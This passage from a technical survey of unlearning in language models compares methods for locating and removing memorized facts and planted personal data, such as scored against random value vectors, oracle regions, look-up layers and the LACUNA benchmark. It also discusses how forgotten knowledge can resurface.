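Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must be given to complete the rest correctly. If a phone number has ten one-digit tokens and the model needs the first two, the extraction strength is 0.8. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average on the retain set.

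To get a curve, Lee and colleagues unlearn until the forget strength is close to 1, then blend the original weights $\theta_o$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, from untouched to fully unlearned. AUES is the area under the curve of retain strength plotted against forget strength for these models. A method that forgot everything without any loss would score 1. The blended models lie on a straight line between two sets of weights, so they differ from the models a developer would get by stopping training early.

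Their other measure, MU95, fixes the amount of damage by reporting forget quality at the blend where TOFU's model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. A value near zero means the test detects no difference between the two models.

### Scored value vectors against random ones

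Lee and colleagues used TOFU's 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, with 10% as the forget set. They selected 10% of a model's value vectors with each score, applied NPO to only those vectors, and did the same with three random selections of 10%. Higher is better on both measures, so an MU95 of -14 is better than one of -16.

| Value vectors updated | Llama 3.1 8B, AUES | Llama 3.1 8B, MU95 | OLMo 2 7B, AUES | OLMo 2 7B, MU95 |
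|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | -14.87 | 0.582 | -14.13 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | -16.61 | 0.517 | -15.17 |
| Activation score | 0.522 | -16.84 | 0.542 | -14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | -15.97 | 0.508 | -16.53 |

Random vectors did best in every column. On Llama, WAGLE trails them in AUES by less than the standard deviation between random selections (0.005), so the two are effectively tied. On OLMo, the other selections trail by 0.040 to 0.074, far more than the standard deviation of 0.001. But even the best MU95 is far below zero, so the test could still easily distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones.

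Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each run so that all of them reached nearly complete forgetting. Random vectors needed a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, while the vectors chosen by WAGLE or the activation score needed only $10^{-5}$. This suggests that the scores did pick out vectors with a stronger effect on the forget set, but those vectors also seem to affect the retain set strongly, as the fluent-text neuron in an earlier example did.

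Lee and colleagues adapted both methods to value vectors, so these aren't quite the originals. For MemFlex, they treated each value vector as a module and set $\mu$ to 0.95. A vector fails the $\mu$ condition only if its two gradients are within about 18 degrees of each other, so selection probably depends mostly on the size of the gradient.

For WAGLE, they averaged the scores of the weights in each vector, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Averaging also changes what the score measures. At one token, the gradient for value vector $v_i$ is $h_i\delta$, the neuron's activation times the loss gradient at the layer's output. Adding up WAGLE's first term over the vector gives

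$$v_i\cdot(h_i\,\delta)\;=\;h_i\,(v_i\cdot\delta)\;=\;h_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}$$

This is the activation times its gradient, a common approximation to zero-out. The adapted score is therefore partly a neuron score of the kind that did poorly at finding planted sentences in INJ.

Lee and colleagues used Llama and WAGLE to check whether the adaptation or other choices explained the result, changing one part of the setup at a time.

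| Change to the setup | Random, AUES | WAGLE, AUES | Random, MU95 | WAGLE, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors instead of 10% | 0.521 | 0.526 | -14.34 | -16.82 |
| RMU instead of NPO | 0.493 | 0.498 | -18.95 | -19.15 |
| 80% of individual weights, as in the original | 0.536 | 0.532 | -11.40 | -13.54 |

WAGLE was slightly ahead on AUES in two cases and behind on MU95 in all three. The last row is the fairest test of the original method, but any two selections of 80% of the weights share at least 60% of all weights, which limits how much difference the choice can make. Lee and colleagues did not run MemFlex in its original form.

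A later comparison that changed far fewer parameters gave a similar result. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared their own method of choosing value vectors with ten others, using data derived from TOFU. They allowed about six million weights to change, roughly 0.3% of the value vectors in Llama 3 8B, one of their two models. Their score subtracts damage to other knowledge from the gain in forgetting. Under NPO, their method beat random selection by 0.005, MemFlex by 0.095 and WAGLE by 0.136. Under SimNPO, the margins were 0.007, 0.210 and 0.298. Random selection ranked third of the ten alternatives under both objectives, well ahead of WAGLE and MemFlex. Qian and colleagues call the margins descriptive because their own method's results come from separate runs, but this doesn't affect how the ten alternatives compare.

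Zhang and colleagues found with their hallucination-guided method that unlearning in scored neurons doesn't always work worse than unlearning in random ones. But their method gates neurons instead of changing weights, so the two results may differ because of the editing method as well as the scores.

### Unlearning where the knowledge is known to be

The scores may have failed because they selected the wrong vectors. To find out whether the right ones would have helped, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

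1. They trained a model on the retain set only, updating all its parameters. The result is the ideal that unlearning should reach.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, letting only those vectors change. These vectors are the oracle region.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from this model, once changing only the oracle region and once changing only a random 10% of the vectors outside it.

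Both regions are random selections of the same size, so the only systematic difference is that one holds the planted knowledge. The comparison therefore separates the effect of storage from that of other properties that might make a neuron a good place to edit, such as responding strongly to the topic.

Lee and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning objectives: weighted gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and DPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer.

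| Model and objective | AUES, random | AUES, oracle | p | MU95, random | MU95, oracle | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | -10.33 | -10.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | -9.45 | -8.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | -13.26 | -13.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | -13.75 | -13.64 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, weighted gradient ascent | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | -13.88 | -13.77 | 0.56 |
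| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | -14.19 | -14.33 | 0.72 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | -13.62 | -13.52 | 0.57 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | -12.95 | -13.62 | 0.57 |

The oracle region did better in nine of the sixteen comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. Every p-value is above 0.3, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The result also held for synthetic personal records from the LUME dataset, including phone numbers and email addresses. With NPO, AUES was 0.482 in the oracle region and 0.473 in the random one (p = 0.44).

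High p-values don't prove that the two regions are equally good. The standard deviation of AUES across seeds was mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, so five seeds could easily miss a true difference of 0.02. A difference as large as the 0.065 between WAGLE and random vectors on OLMo should have been detectable.

Lee and colleagues also considered whether the right location gave no advantage because these objectives only require a change in the model's outputs or in the states of one layer. They therefore trained the model to match the ideal model's MLP outputs at every layer, a more specific target that the oracle region can meet perfectly by returning its vectors to their old values. But when they tested one oracle region and three random ones on Llama, the random regions again gave comparable tradeoffs between forgetting and retaining.

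They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing a fixed set of parameters. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict which edits succeed, but the new conclusion goes further because it comes from an experiment where the location of the knowledge was known. *LACUNA*, which plants personal data in a model, reports an opposing result, so the conclusion may depend on how the knowledge got into the weights.

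### How a random region can cancel knowledge stored elsewhere

A random region can succeed for the same reason that an edit to layer 15 could hide "Seattle": the contributions add up, so one can cancel another. Suppose planting changed each value vector $v_i$ in the oracle region $T$ by $\Delta_i$. To hide the planted knowledge, unlearning in another region $R$ of the same layer has to find changes $u_j$ such that

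$$\sum_{i\in T} h_i(x)\,\Delta_i \;+\; \sum_{j\in R} h_j(x)\,u_j \;\approx\; 0$$

for the inputs $x$ that it trains on. In the oracle region, subtracting every $\Delta_i$ solves the problem for all inputs. A solution in $R$ may work only for inputs similar to those in training.

For example, suppose one planted neuron adds 4 to the score of the right digit whenever its activation is 1, and two neurons in another region are free to change. Adding $-\tfrac{8}{3}$ to the first free neuron's effect on that digit and $+\tfrac{4}{3}$ to the second's gives these results:

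| Prompt | Planted neuron's activation | Free neurons' activations | Added to the digit's score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name | 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Another person's name | 0 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's name, reworded prompt | 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 2.67 |

The model no longer gives the number in response to the prompt used for unlearning, and the other person's entry is intact. On the reworded prompt, two-thirds of the planted effect remains.

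Unlearning can satisfy more prompts at once when more neurons are free to change. Lee and colleagues unlearned 400 question-and-answer pairs using ten percent of Llama's value vectors, which is about 46,000 vectors, or 188 million weights. With that many weights to adjust, it isn't very surprising that changing a random region can cancel the answers without disturbing much else. A region of a few hundred vectors would be a harder test, and location might matter more there. Qian and colleagues used random selections much smaller than 10%, but they were testing scores, not an oracle region.

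### Whether the knowledge can come back

When Lee and colleagues unlearned in a random region, the planted vectors that stored the forget set did not change, so this kind of unlearning can only suppress the knowledge, however well it scores. Unlearning in the oracle region could have removed the knowledge, but it may instead have added a canceling change to the same vectors. Comparing those vectors with the ideal model's would show which happened, but Lee and colleagues report only how the models behave.

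An attacker can try to recover unlearned knowledge with prompts or further training. According to Ren and colleagues, models can still give the right answer after unlearning with gradient ascent when prompted with only part of the original question. Fine-tuning can also bring back forgotten content even when the new training data doesn't contain it.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) measures extraction strength again after such resurfacing attacks, using TOFU and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For every unlearning method, training on forget and retain examples together recovered the most forgotten content. Some models seemed robust when the attacker had only retain data, but an attacker who also had forget data could recover most of the forgotten content.

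Lee and colleagues ran no attacks of this kind, so their results leave open whether unlearning in the right place is harder to reverse.

The experiment also covers only MLP value vectors, not attention. Freezing 90% of the value vectors and all other parameters while a model learns is artificial. Lee and colleagues chose to train 10% of the value vectors partly because training then worked about as well as when every parameter could change. They hoped this would make the results carry over to ordinary models, but they acknowledge that this is unclear.

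### Gradient masks without and with a random control

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) reports that gradient-based selection improves unlearning, but it doesn't include a comparison with a random selection of equal size. The method scores MLP units with a form of integrated gradients that takes only three or five steps. It then runs gradient difference with an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature, updating only the selected units and the attention layers.

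SIMU defines a "neuron" differently from the other neuron methods. Its neuron totals, 131,072 for Llama 2 7B and 32,768 for OLMo 1B, equal the number of layers times the length of a layer's output, so each neuron is one entry of that output. Updating a neuron therefore changes one entry in every value vector of the layer.

The table compares SIMU with an unmasked version that uses the same optimizer and objective. The aggregate score combines forgetting, retention and resistance to an attack that tries to identify training data.

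| Model and dataset | Units selected | Score without mask | Score with SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 0.6% | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Llama 2 7B, LUME | 1.4% | 0.607 | 0.659 |
| OLMo 1B, TOFU | 90% | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| OLMo 1B, LUME | 70% | 0.728 | 0.740 |

On TOFU, Llama answered 78% of the retain questions correctly after unlearning with SIMU, compared with 72% without the mask. But it still answered 20% of the forget questions, compared with 10% without the mask. This looks more like exchanging some forgetting for better retention than improving the tradeoff between the two.

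Freezing most of the MLP weights could protect other knowledge regardless of which units remain trainable. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on OLMo, selecting fewer units generally improved retention, which would fit that explanation as well as theirs. Leaving out units that mattered for the retain set made the results slightly worse, though it should have helped if precise selection were responsible for the benefit.

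Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, did use a random control of equal size, though with image classifiers. They tested the mask from SalUn, an unlearning method for image models that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the data to be forgotten (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *SalUn*). They trained ResNet-18 to forget one class of images at a time by assigning those images random wrong labels. They updated either the half of the weights that SalUn selected, a random half, or all of them, and kept the rest of the training the same.

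All three versions stopped naming the forgotten class. To see what remained inside the network, Habbati and colleagues averaged its internal features for five images of that class and tested whether other images of the class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 93.2% of images were closer with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% in a network retrained without the class. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Habbati and colleagues tested for equivalence directly and found that the three versions differed by less than five percentage points, with p-values below 0.001.

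They explain this by noting that, before they applied any mask, about 92% of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the later layers, so every mask mostly allowed changes in the same part of the network. SalUn's masks for different classes also overlapped with each other about as much as they did with masks computed from the retain set, so the method was selecting weights that matter for images in general.

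In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer, leaving only the earlier 25% of the weights trainable. The network still forgot, and accuracy on the forgotten class fell to between 0% and 4%. Large gradients in the late layers, one part of the explanation above, therefore can't be the reason that any mask works, since the network also forgot when only weights with small gradients could change.

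Location did affect what remained in the features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the five-image test recovered 59.0% of the forgotten images after early-layer updates and 25.5% after SalUn's later-layer updates, the same as after retraining. But a simple classifier trained on the features still recognized the forgotten class about 92% of the time after either kind of update, compared with 87% after retraining.

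## Locating the step that looks a fact up

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from unlearning in the region that held the planted facts, but they didn't try to bring those facts back. The best evidence that localization matters comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), in which Guo, Syed and colleagues tried to recover facts after unlearning. They removed or replaced facts by changing different parts of a model, then asked for the facts in another format and retrained the model on some of them. How well a change held up depended on how they had chosen the parts.

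### Look-up and read-out

A model that completes "Boris Diaw plays the sport of" with "basketball" seems to do so in steps. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that later attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the early MLPs retrieve many facts about the subject at once, and attention heads then pick out the one that completes the prompt. Guo and colleagues call these steps fact lookup and attribute extraction. Attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the two steps aren't fully separate.

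The parts of a model that read out stored facts are shared across many facts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to words like "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports together. Other heads attend mainly to the subject's name and sometimes supply attributes that the question didn't ask for.

A score based on the final answer can favor read-out. Suppose six MLP layers each add one-sixth of the "basketball" signal to the vector for the name, and one attention head copies the total to the end of the prompt. Switching off one MLP layer removes a sixth of the signal, while switching off the head removes all of it. The head therefore gets the top score although it stores nothing about Diaw, much like neuron $c$ in the three-neuron network. If a developer disables the head, the model fails on this prompt. But on a multiple-choice question the model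 may use a different head, which can still copy "basketball" from the vector for the name.

### Finding the look-up layers

Guo and colleagues used two datasets. One links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. The other is CounterFact, the collection of facts that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME. Guo and colleagues kept only the CounterFact facts for which the model gave the correct answer a probability above 50%.

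They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. They treated the MLPs in those layers as the look-up region.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they used path patching, which corrupts what one part of a model passes to another and leaves all its other connections alone. They first searched for parts that directly affect the final scores and called these the read-out mechanism, $E$. They then scored each MLP $m$ by its effect through $E$:

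$$S(m)\;=\;D-D_{m\to E}$$

Here $D$ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one, and $D_{m\to E}$ is the same difference after corrupting only what $m$ passes to $E$. Like causal tracing, this method measures an effect on the final answer, but it counts only the effect that passes through the read-out parts. This separates an MLP that supplies a fact from one that writes the answer directly. In Gemma-2-9B, the method selected the MLPs in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17.

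Both searches left out attention. Guo and colleagues found early attention heads that affected the information about sports, but they followed earlier work that had attributed the look-up to the MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the last subject token, so a region made only of MLPs might miss much of the look-up in those models.

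For comparison, Guo and colleagues also selected parts of the model by causal tracing and by attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of swapping each part's activations. Attribution patching favored read-out, as expected from the six-layer example. For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B, it selected 60% of the parameters in the read-out MLPs and only 9% of those in the look-up region. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively, so it didn't favor read-out on this model. On the other two models, it mostly selected later layers.

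Causal tracing also pointed to early-to-middle MLPs in a model that answers questions about pictures of people. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) then tested whether those layers store the facts. They copied weights from a model fine-tuned on personal profiles into the original model, which had never seen the profiles. Copying only the MLP weights had 79% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights had 58%. The largest gains came from layers 8 to 15, which overlap the range of 7 to 12 found by causal tracing. A score based on the final answer can therefore locate where facts are stored, at least when researchers examine MLPs and attention separately.

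### Changing the question format

To change a fact, Guo and colleagues trained only the chosen region. Their loss had a term for the change they wanted and two terms for preserving other facts and ordinary text. The table uses figures from the first version of their paper and shows how often models still gave the original answer, so lower is better. The athlete columns cover unlearning in Gemma-7B, and the CounterFact columns cover replacing true answers with false ones in Gemma-2-9B.

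| Parameters changed | All basketball players, original prompt | Same, multiple choice | 16 athletes, original prompt | Same, multiple choice | 16 CounterFact facts, original prompt | Same, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.034 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.295 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.000 | 0.481 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.944 |
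| Random parts | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.411 |

Unlearning in the look-up region worked best on every multiple-choice test. After unlearning basketball in the components located by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still chose it 77% of the time from a list of four.

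Several of these comparisons are unfair, though. Training random parts left 95% of the basketball answers intact even on the original prompt, so there was no unlearning to test for robustness. Three of the six runs on 16 athletes also failed to unlearn. All the runs used the same learning rate, which evidently didn't suit every region.

The CounterFact columns are a better test because every run removed the original answers from the original prompt. Multiple-choice accuracy fell as the selection included more of the look-up region, from 0.944 with 9% of it to 0.481 with 36% and 0.295 with all of it. The look-up explanation predicts this pattern, although the last two figures differ by only about three of the 16 facts. On reworded prompts, where the answer takes the same form as before, causal tracing did as well as the look-up region (0.032 and 0.035).

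In the revised version, Guo and colleagues used three models and up to 64 facts, and tuned the learning rates. Edits to all regions then worked about equally well on the original prompts. When they edited models to give athletes a false sport, those edited in the look-up region chose that sport on multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than those edited elsewhere. Editing the look-up region also worked better on multiple-choice questions than editing randomly chosen MLPs in all four editing tasks. They edited the random MLPs with learning rates tuned for the look-up region, which may have slightly disadvantaged those edits.

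Side effects are weaker evidence for choosing this region. After 16 athletes were unlearned in Gemma-7B, the model still gave the correct sport for 97.5% of the other athletes when only the look-up MLPs had been changed, compared with 57.0% when the whole model had been. Its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 0.615 and 0.540 respectively. But in the basketball experiment, changing the parts chosen by causal tracing preserved the MMLU score about as well as changing the look-up region (0.611 and 0.613). On CounterFact, changing random parts did remove the original answers, and it preserved similar facts slightly better than changing the look-up region (0.757 and 0.733). Changing fewer parameters could explain most of the protection.

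### Relearning and traces inside the model

Guo and colleagues also retrained edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the look-up region.

The contrast is weaker evidence for the look-up region than it seems. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the results for random parts, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" with those for the look-up region. So causal tracing did unusually badly, much as scored value vectors did worse than random ones in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a model that gets only 20% right is probably still biased toward the false sport it learned during editing, which is different from having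 no information about the athlete.

Tests on other facts gave no clear comparison between the edited regions. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% regardless of which region was edited. When the edit changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half of the players restored the correct sport for all the others, because the model could apply the same correction to everyone.

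Guo and colleagues applied probes to the edited models to look for traces of the original answer. Probes in the early layers could still identify the true sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching. The probes identified it least often after edits to the look-up region, though in Gemma-2-9B the random-MLP, all-MLP and whole-model edits reduced the probes' accuracy about as much.

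Some of this difference is unavoidable. A layer's output depends only on that layer and the ones before it, so an edit to layer 20 can't change a probe's results at layer 10. The probes do confirm that late edits leave the information in place, where another route could use it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) finds a related problem after unlearning: some attention heads, mostly in later layers, still carry the original answer.

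### Could depth alone explain the gain?

Guo and colleagues gave the look-up region, the traced selections and the random selections the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the differences in their results. In a separate test that switched off weights instead of training them, the look-up region also did better when the same number of weights were switched off.

Depth is harder to rule out as an explanation. An edit to an early layer changes the vector for the athlete's name before later layers read it, so it can affect every question format, even if that layer never stored the sport and the edit only cancels what another layer wrote. Editing randomly chosen MLPs doesn't control for this because they are spread over the whole network. Training all MLPs doesn't either, because training can fit the original prompt by changing the late ones.

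The missing control is to edit MLPs at a similar depth that path patching did not select. In Gemma-2-9B, layers 0–2, 6, 11–13 and 18–21 would provide eleven such MLPs, the same number as in the look-up region. If editing those worked equally well, searching for look-up layers would have been no more useful than choosing layers from the first half of the network.

Evidence from other methods suggests that the choice of layers matters, but not that earlier layers are always better. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports poor unlearning when only the last two layers could change, despite their large gradients. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that causal tracing at the last subject token in Llama 3.1 and 3.2 pointed to the lowest MLPs, but editing them badly damaged the models' general abilities. Its method edits middle layers instead.

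Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, provide separate evidence that later layers mostly read out an answer that is already there. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU and another without the forget set. While the second model processed a forget-set question, they replaced its internal state at the current token with the first model's state from the same layer. The second model's accuracy on the next token rose from 0.61 to 1.00. (It started at 0.61 because many words in an answer are easy to predict.)

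Transferring the state after the last layer must succeed, since the model only has to convert it into a word. More informatively, the transfer also worked from intermediate layers, and the earliest reliable layer varied widely between tokens. Kim and colleagues estimated this layer for each token and applied the forget loss there. That worked better than using the best single layer for all tokens, or shifting every token's estimated layer earlier or later by the same amount. A fixed depth therefore doesn't fully explain the result, though these comparisons come from a single run. Assigning the estimated layers to the wrong tokens would be a stricter control.

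Their boundary also differs from Guo and colleagues' because theirs marks where the answer is ready at the end of the text so far, after attention has copied it from the subject's name. The experiment supports distinguishing between forming an answer and outputting it, but it doesn't confirm that a particular set of early MLPs stores the fact.

### A control matched by layer

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) controlled for depth, but they studied a behavior instead of a fact. They scored rows of weight matrices in both the attention and MLP layers, where each row computes one number of the matrix's output.

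They first tested seven ways of ranking rows on five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. A good ranking should put dispensable rows at the bottom, so they set the lowest 30% to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Ranking | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 66 |
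| Integrated gradients | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 |
| Average activation | 139,874 |
| Weight size times input size | 360,083 |
| Random | 762,286 |
| Weight size | about 1,050,000 |

Relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network, dividing it among the parts of each layer. Relevance propagation, integrated gradients and a combination of the two beat the four simpler rankings on all five models. Even the best of these three did real harm, lowering average accuracy on eight tasks from 0.671 to 0.392.

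The evidence is less clear for the top of the ranking, which is the part an unlearning method uses. Removing the highest-ranked 30% of rows ruined every model under every ranking. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the rows that relevance propagation ranked highest did slightly less damage than removing random rows.

Average activation also shows that a consistent ranking can be wrong. Its rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, yet the lowest-ranked rows were essential.

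For the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four chat models refuse more harmful requests. They measured how strongly a model favored openings like "I must decline" over openings like "Sure", and looked for rows that pushed it toward complying:

$$S_i \;=\; I_i^{\text{harmful}}-I_i^{\text{harmless}}-\lambda\,r_i$$

Here $I_i$ is row $i$'s rank by how much it promotes compliance, computed separately for 64 harmful prompts and 64 matched harmless ones. The last term lowers the score of rows that matter for ordinary text, where $r_i$ is row $i$'s importance for that text and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

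In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the 2% of rows ranked highest by relevance propagation made the model refuse 92.6% of crime-related requests and 81.4% of hateful ones. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, and the model refused 26.4% and 27.4%, so depth can't explain the difference. However, they ran the control for only one model and one ranking, with three random selections per topic, and they had chosen the settings to suit the relevance-based selection.

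The edits also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound harmful, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, the method required zeroing 10% of the rows, which destroyed the model's ability to solve arithmetic problems.

### Why refusal may be easier to find than a phone number

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows for refusal, yet both selections worked. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are enough to produce refusal, without claiming that any one set is necessary. Like backup neurons, this redundancy makes a fact harder to remove. It also makes a behavior easier to add, because a method needs to find only one of the sets.

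There is also more data for scoring refusal than for scoring a phone number. Refusal shows up in the first few words of a reply and across many prompts, so averaging over 64 pairs can cancel much of the noise. The model may produce a particular phone number in response to only a few prompts, and each digit is a separate prediction.

The chat models could already refuse some requests, so the edit only had to make refusals more common, whether at an early step or at the read-out. The step matters more for a phone number, because a change to the read-out leaves the number in the model. A comparable test for facts would score rows on the owner's name against other names and zero the highest-scoring ones, with random rows from the same layers as a control. It would then have to check the original prompt, new question formats and relearning.

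## Personal data planted in known weights

Guo and colleagues' case for localization depends on their inference about where a model looks up facts. For *LACUNA*, released in July 2026, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues instead trained the personal details of invented people into weights they had chosen in advance. They then compared unlearning methods with an oracle that was given the locations of those weights, and tried to recover the details after unlearning.

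### Six groups of invented people

Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 profiles from PANORAMA, a collection of synthetic people whose details appear in wiki-style articles, social media posts, forum discussions and marketplace listings. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights that did not overlap with any other group's mask. All weights were eligible except the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks.

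They then continued pretraining two models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on 4.3 billion tokens of general text, 1.4 billion tokens about the people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. When a sample concerned someone in one of the groups, training changed only that group's weights. General text had no mask, so it could change any weight. Three groups make up the forget set and three the retain set. The forget mask therefore covers 15% of the eligible weights, the retain mask covers another 15%, and the remaining 70% were never trained on the profiles.

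With smaller masks, covering 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized the details well enough for a test. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, which worked about as well. The released models use scattered single weights because that choice doesn't depend on the architecture.

They trained small LoRA modules in the last two layers on 150 of the profiles so that the models would answer questions. After the planting, accuracy on four tests of general ability stayed within about 4 percentage points of the original models' accuracy. The 7B model revealed more personal details than the 1B model, and both revealed fewer than models trained on the same data without masks. A classifier trained to recognize masked weights barely did better than guessing, so an unlearning method can't easily find the mask by looking for unusual weights.

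The final test uses only people whose details the model could recite. For each of four fields (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license number), it has 100 people to forget and 100 to remember. The test always pairs sets from different fields, so a model might have to forget some people's email addresses and remember other people's license numbers. It does this because some methods had done badly in early trials when both sets held the same kind of detail. This makes retention easier than in the phone-number case, where the model is most likely to lose other people's phone numbers.

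### Measuring where unlearning changed the weights

Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask scores higher for change than a randomly chosen weight outside it:

$$\text{precision}\;=\;P(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,P(s_i=s_j)$$

Weight $i$ is inside the mask, weight $j$ is outside, and $s$ is the score for change. Suppose unlearning changes two planted weights by 3 and 1, and two other weights by 2 and 0. The planted weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so precision is 0.75. A method that ignores the mask gets 0.5.

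Boglioni and colleagues calculated $s$ in several ways. Some versions measure how far a weight moved, some measure how far it moved back toward its value before planting, and some measure how much more it moved than it did under the same method in a model without masked planting. They also combined these measures with a trained classifier. For each method they report the version that gives the highest precision, which favors the method.

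They tested three existing methods: SimNPO, which can change every weight; MemFlex, which selects modules by their gradients; and AlphaEdit, an editing method based on MEMIT. Their oracle runs gradient difference and can change only the weights in the forget mask. For email addresses in the 1B model, precision was 0.500 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.915 for the oracle. The figures for the other fields and the 7B model are almost the same.

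The oracle's precision is high by design because it can't change weights outside the mask. Precision could still fall below 1 if some planted weights never moved. If 17% of them stayed exactly the same, they would tie with the unchanged weights outside the mask, and precision would be 0.915.

The low figures also follow largely from the design. A weight's gradient depends on the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output, not on the mask. Because the mask is scattered at random, a planted weight and an unplanted neighbor in the same row get gradients of about the same size. A method that follows the gradient will change both, so we'd expect a figure close to SimNPO's 0.515.

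Selecting whole neurons or modules can't help either, because planted weights make up the same share, 15%, of nearly all of them. Boglioni and colleagues measured precision for AlphaEdit and MemFlex within only the parts that each method may edit, and it was no better. *LACUNA* shows that these methods don't single out the planted weights, but it can't show that they chose the wrong neurons or layers, because the planted weights were spread so evenly. Qian and colleagues later used the 7B model and found that value vectors chosen at random did worse than most of those chosen by score. The even spread makes it unlikely that the scores did better by finding the planted weights. Masks made of whole neurons would be a fairer test of methods that select neurons.

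Precision also describes the weight changes that unlearning made, not an attribution score. Even if a score ranked the planted weights correctly, the training that follows could still change other weights. Researchers could test a score directly by using it as $s$ in the formula, but Boglioni and colleagues don't report such a test.

### AlphaEdit and overlapping questions

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a safeguard to the way ROME and MEMIT edit a key-value matrix $W$. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, explain how it works. The method collects the keys of knowledge it should preserve as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. It then finds the directions that those keys don't use, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. This gives $PK_0=0$, so for any change $\Delta$,

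$$(W+\Delta P)\,K_0 \;=\; WK_0$$

However large the edit is, the matrix still returns the old values for the preserved keys.

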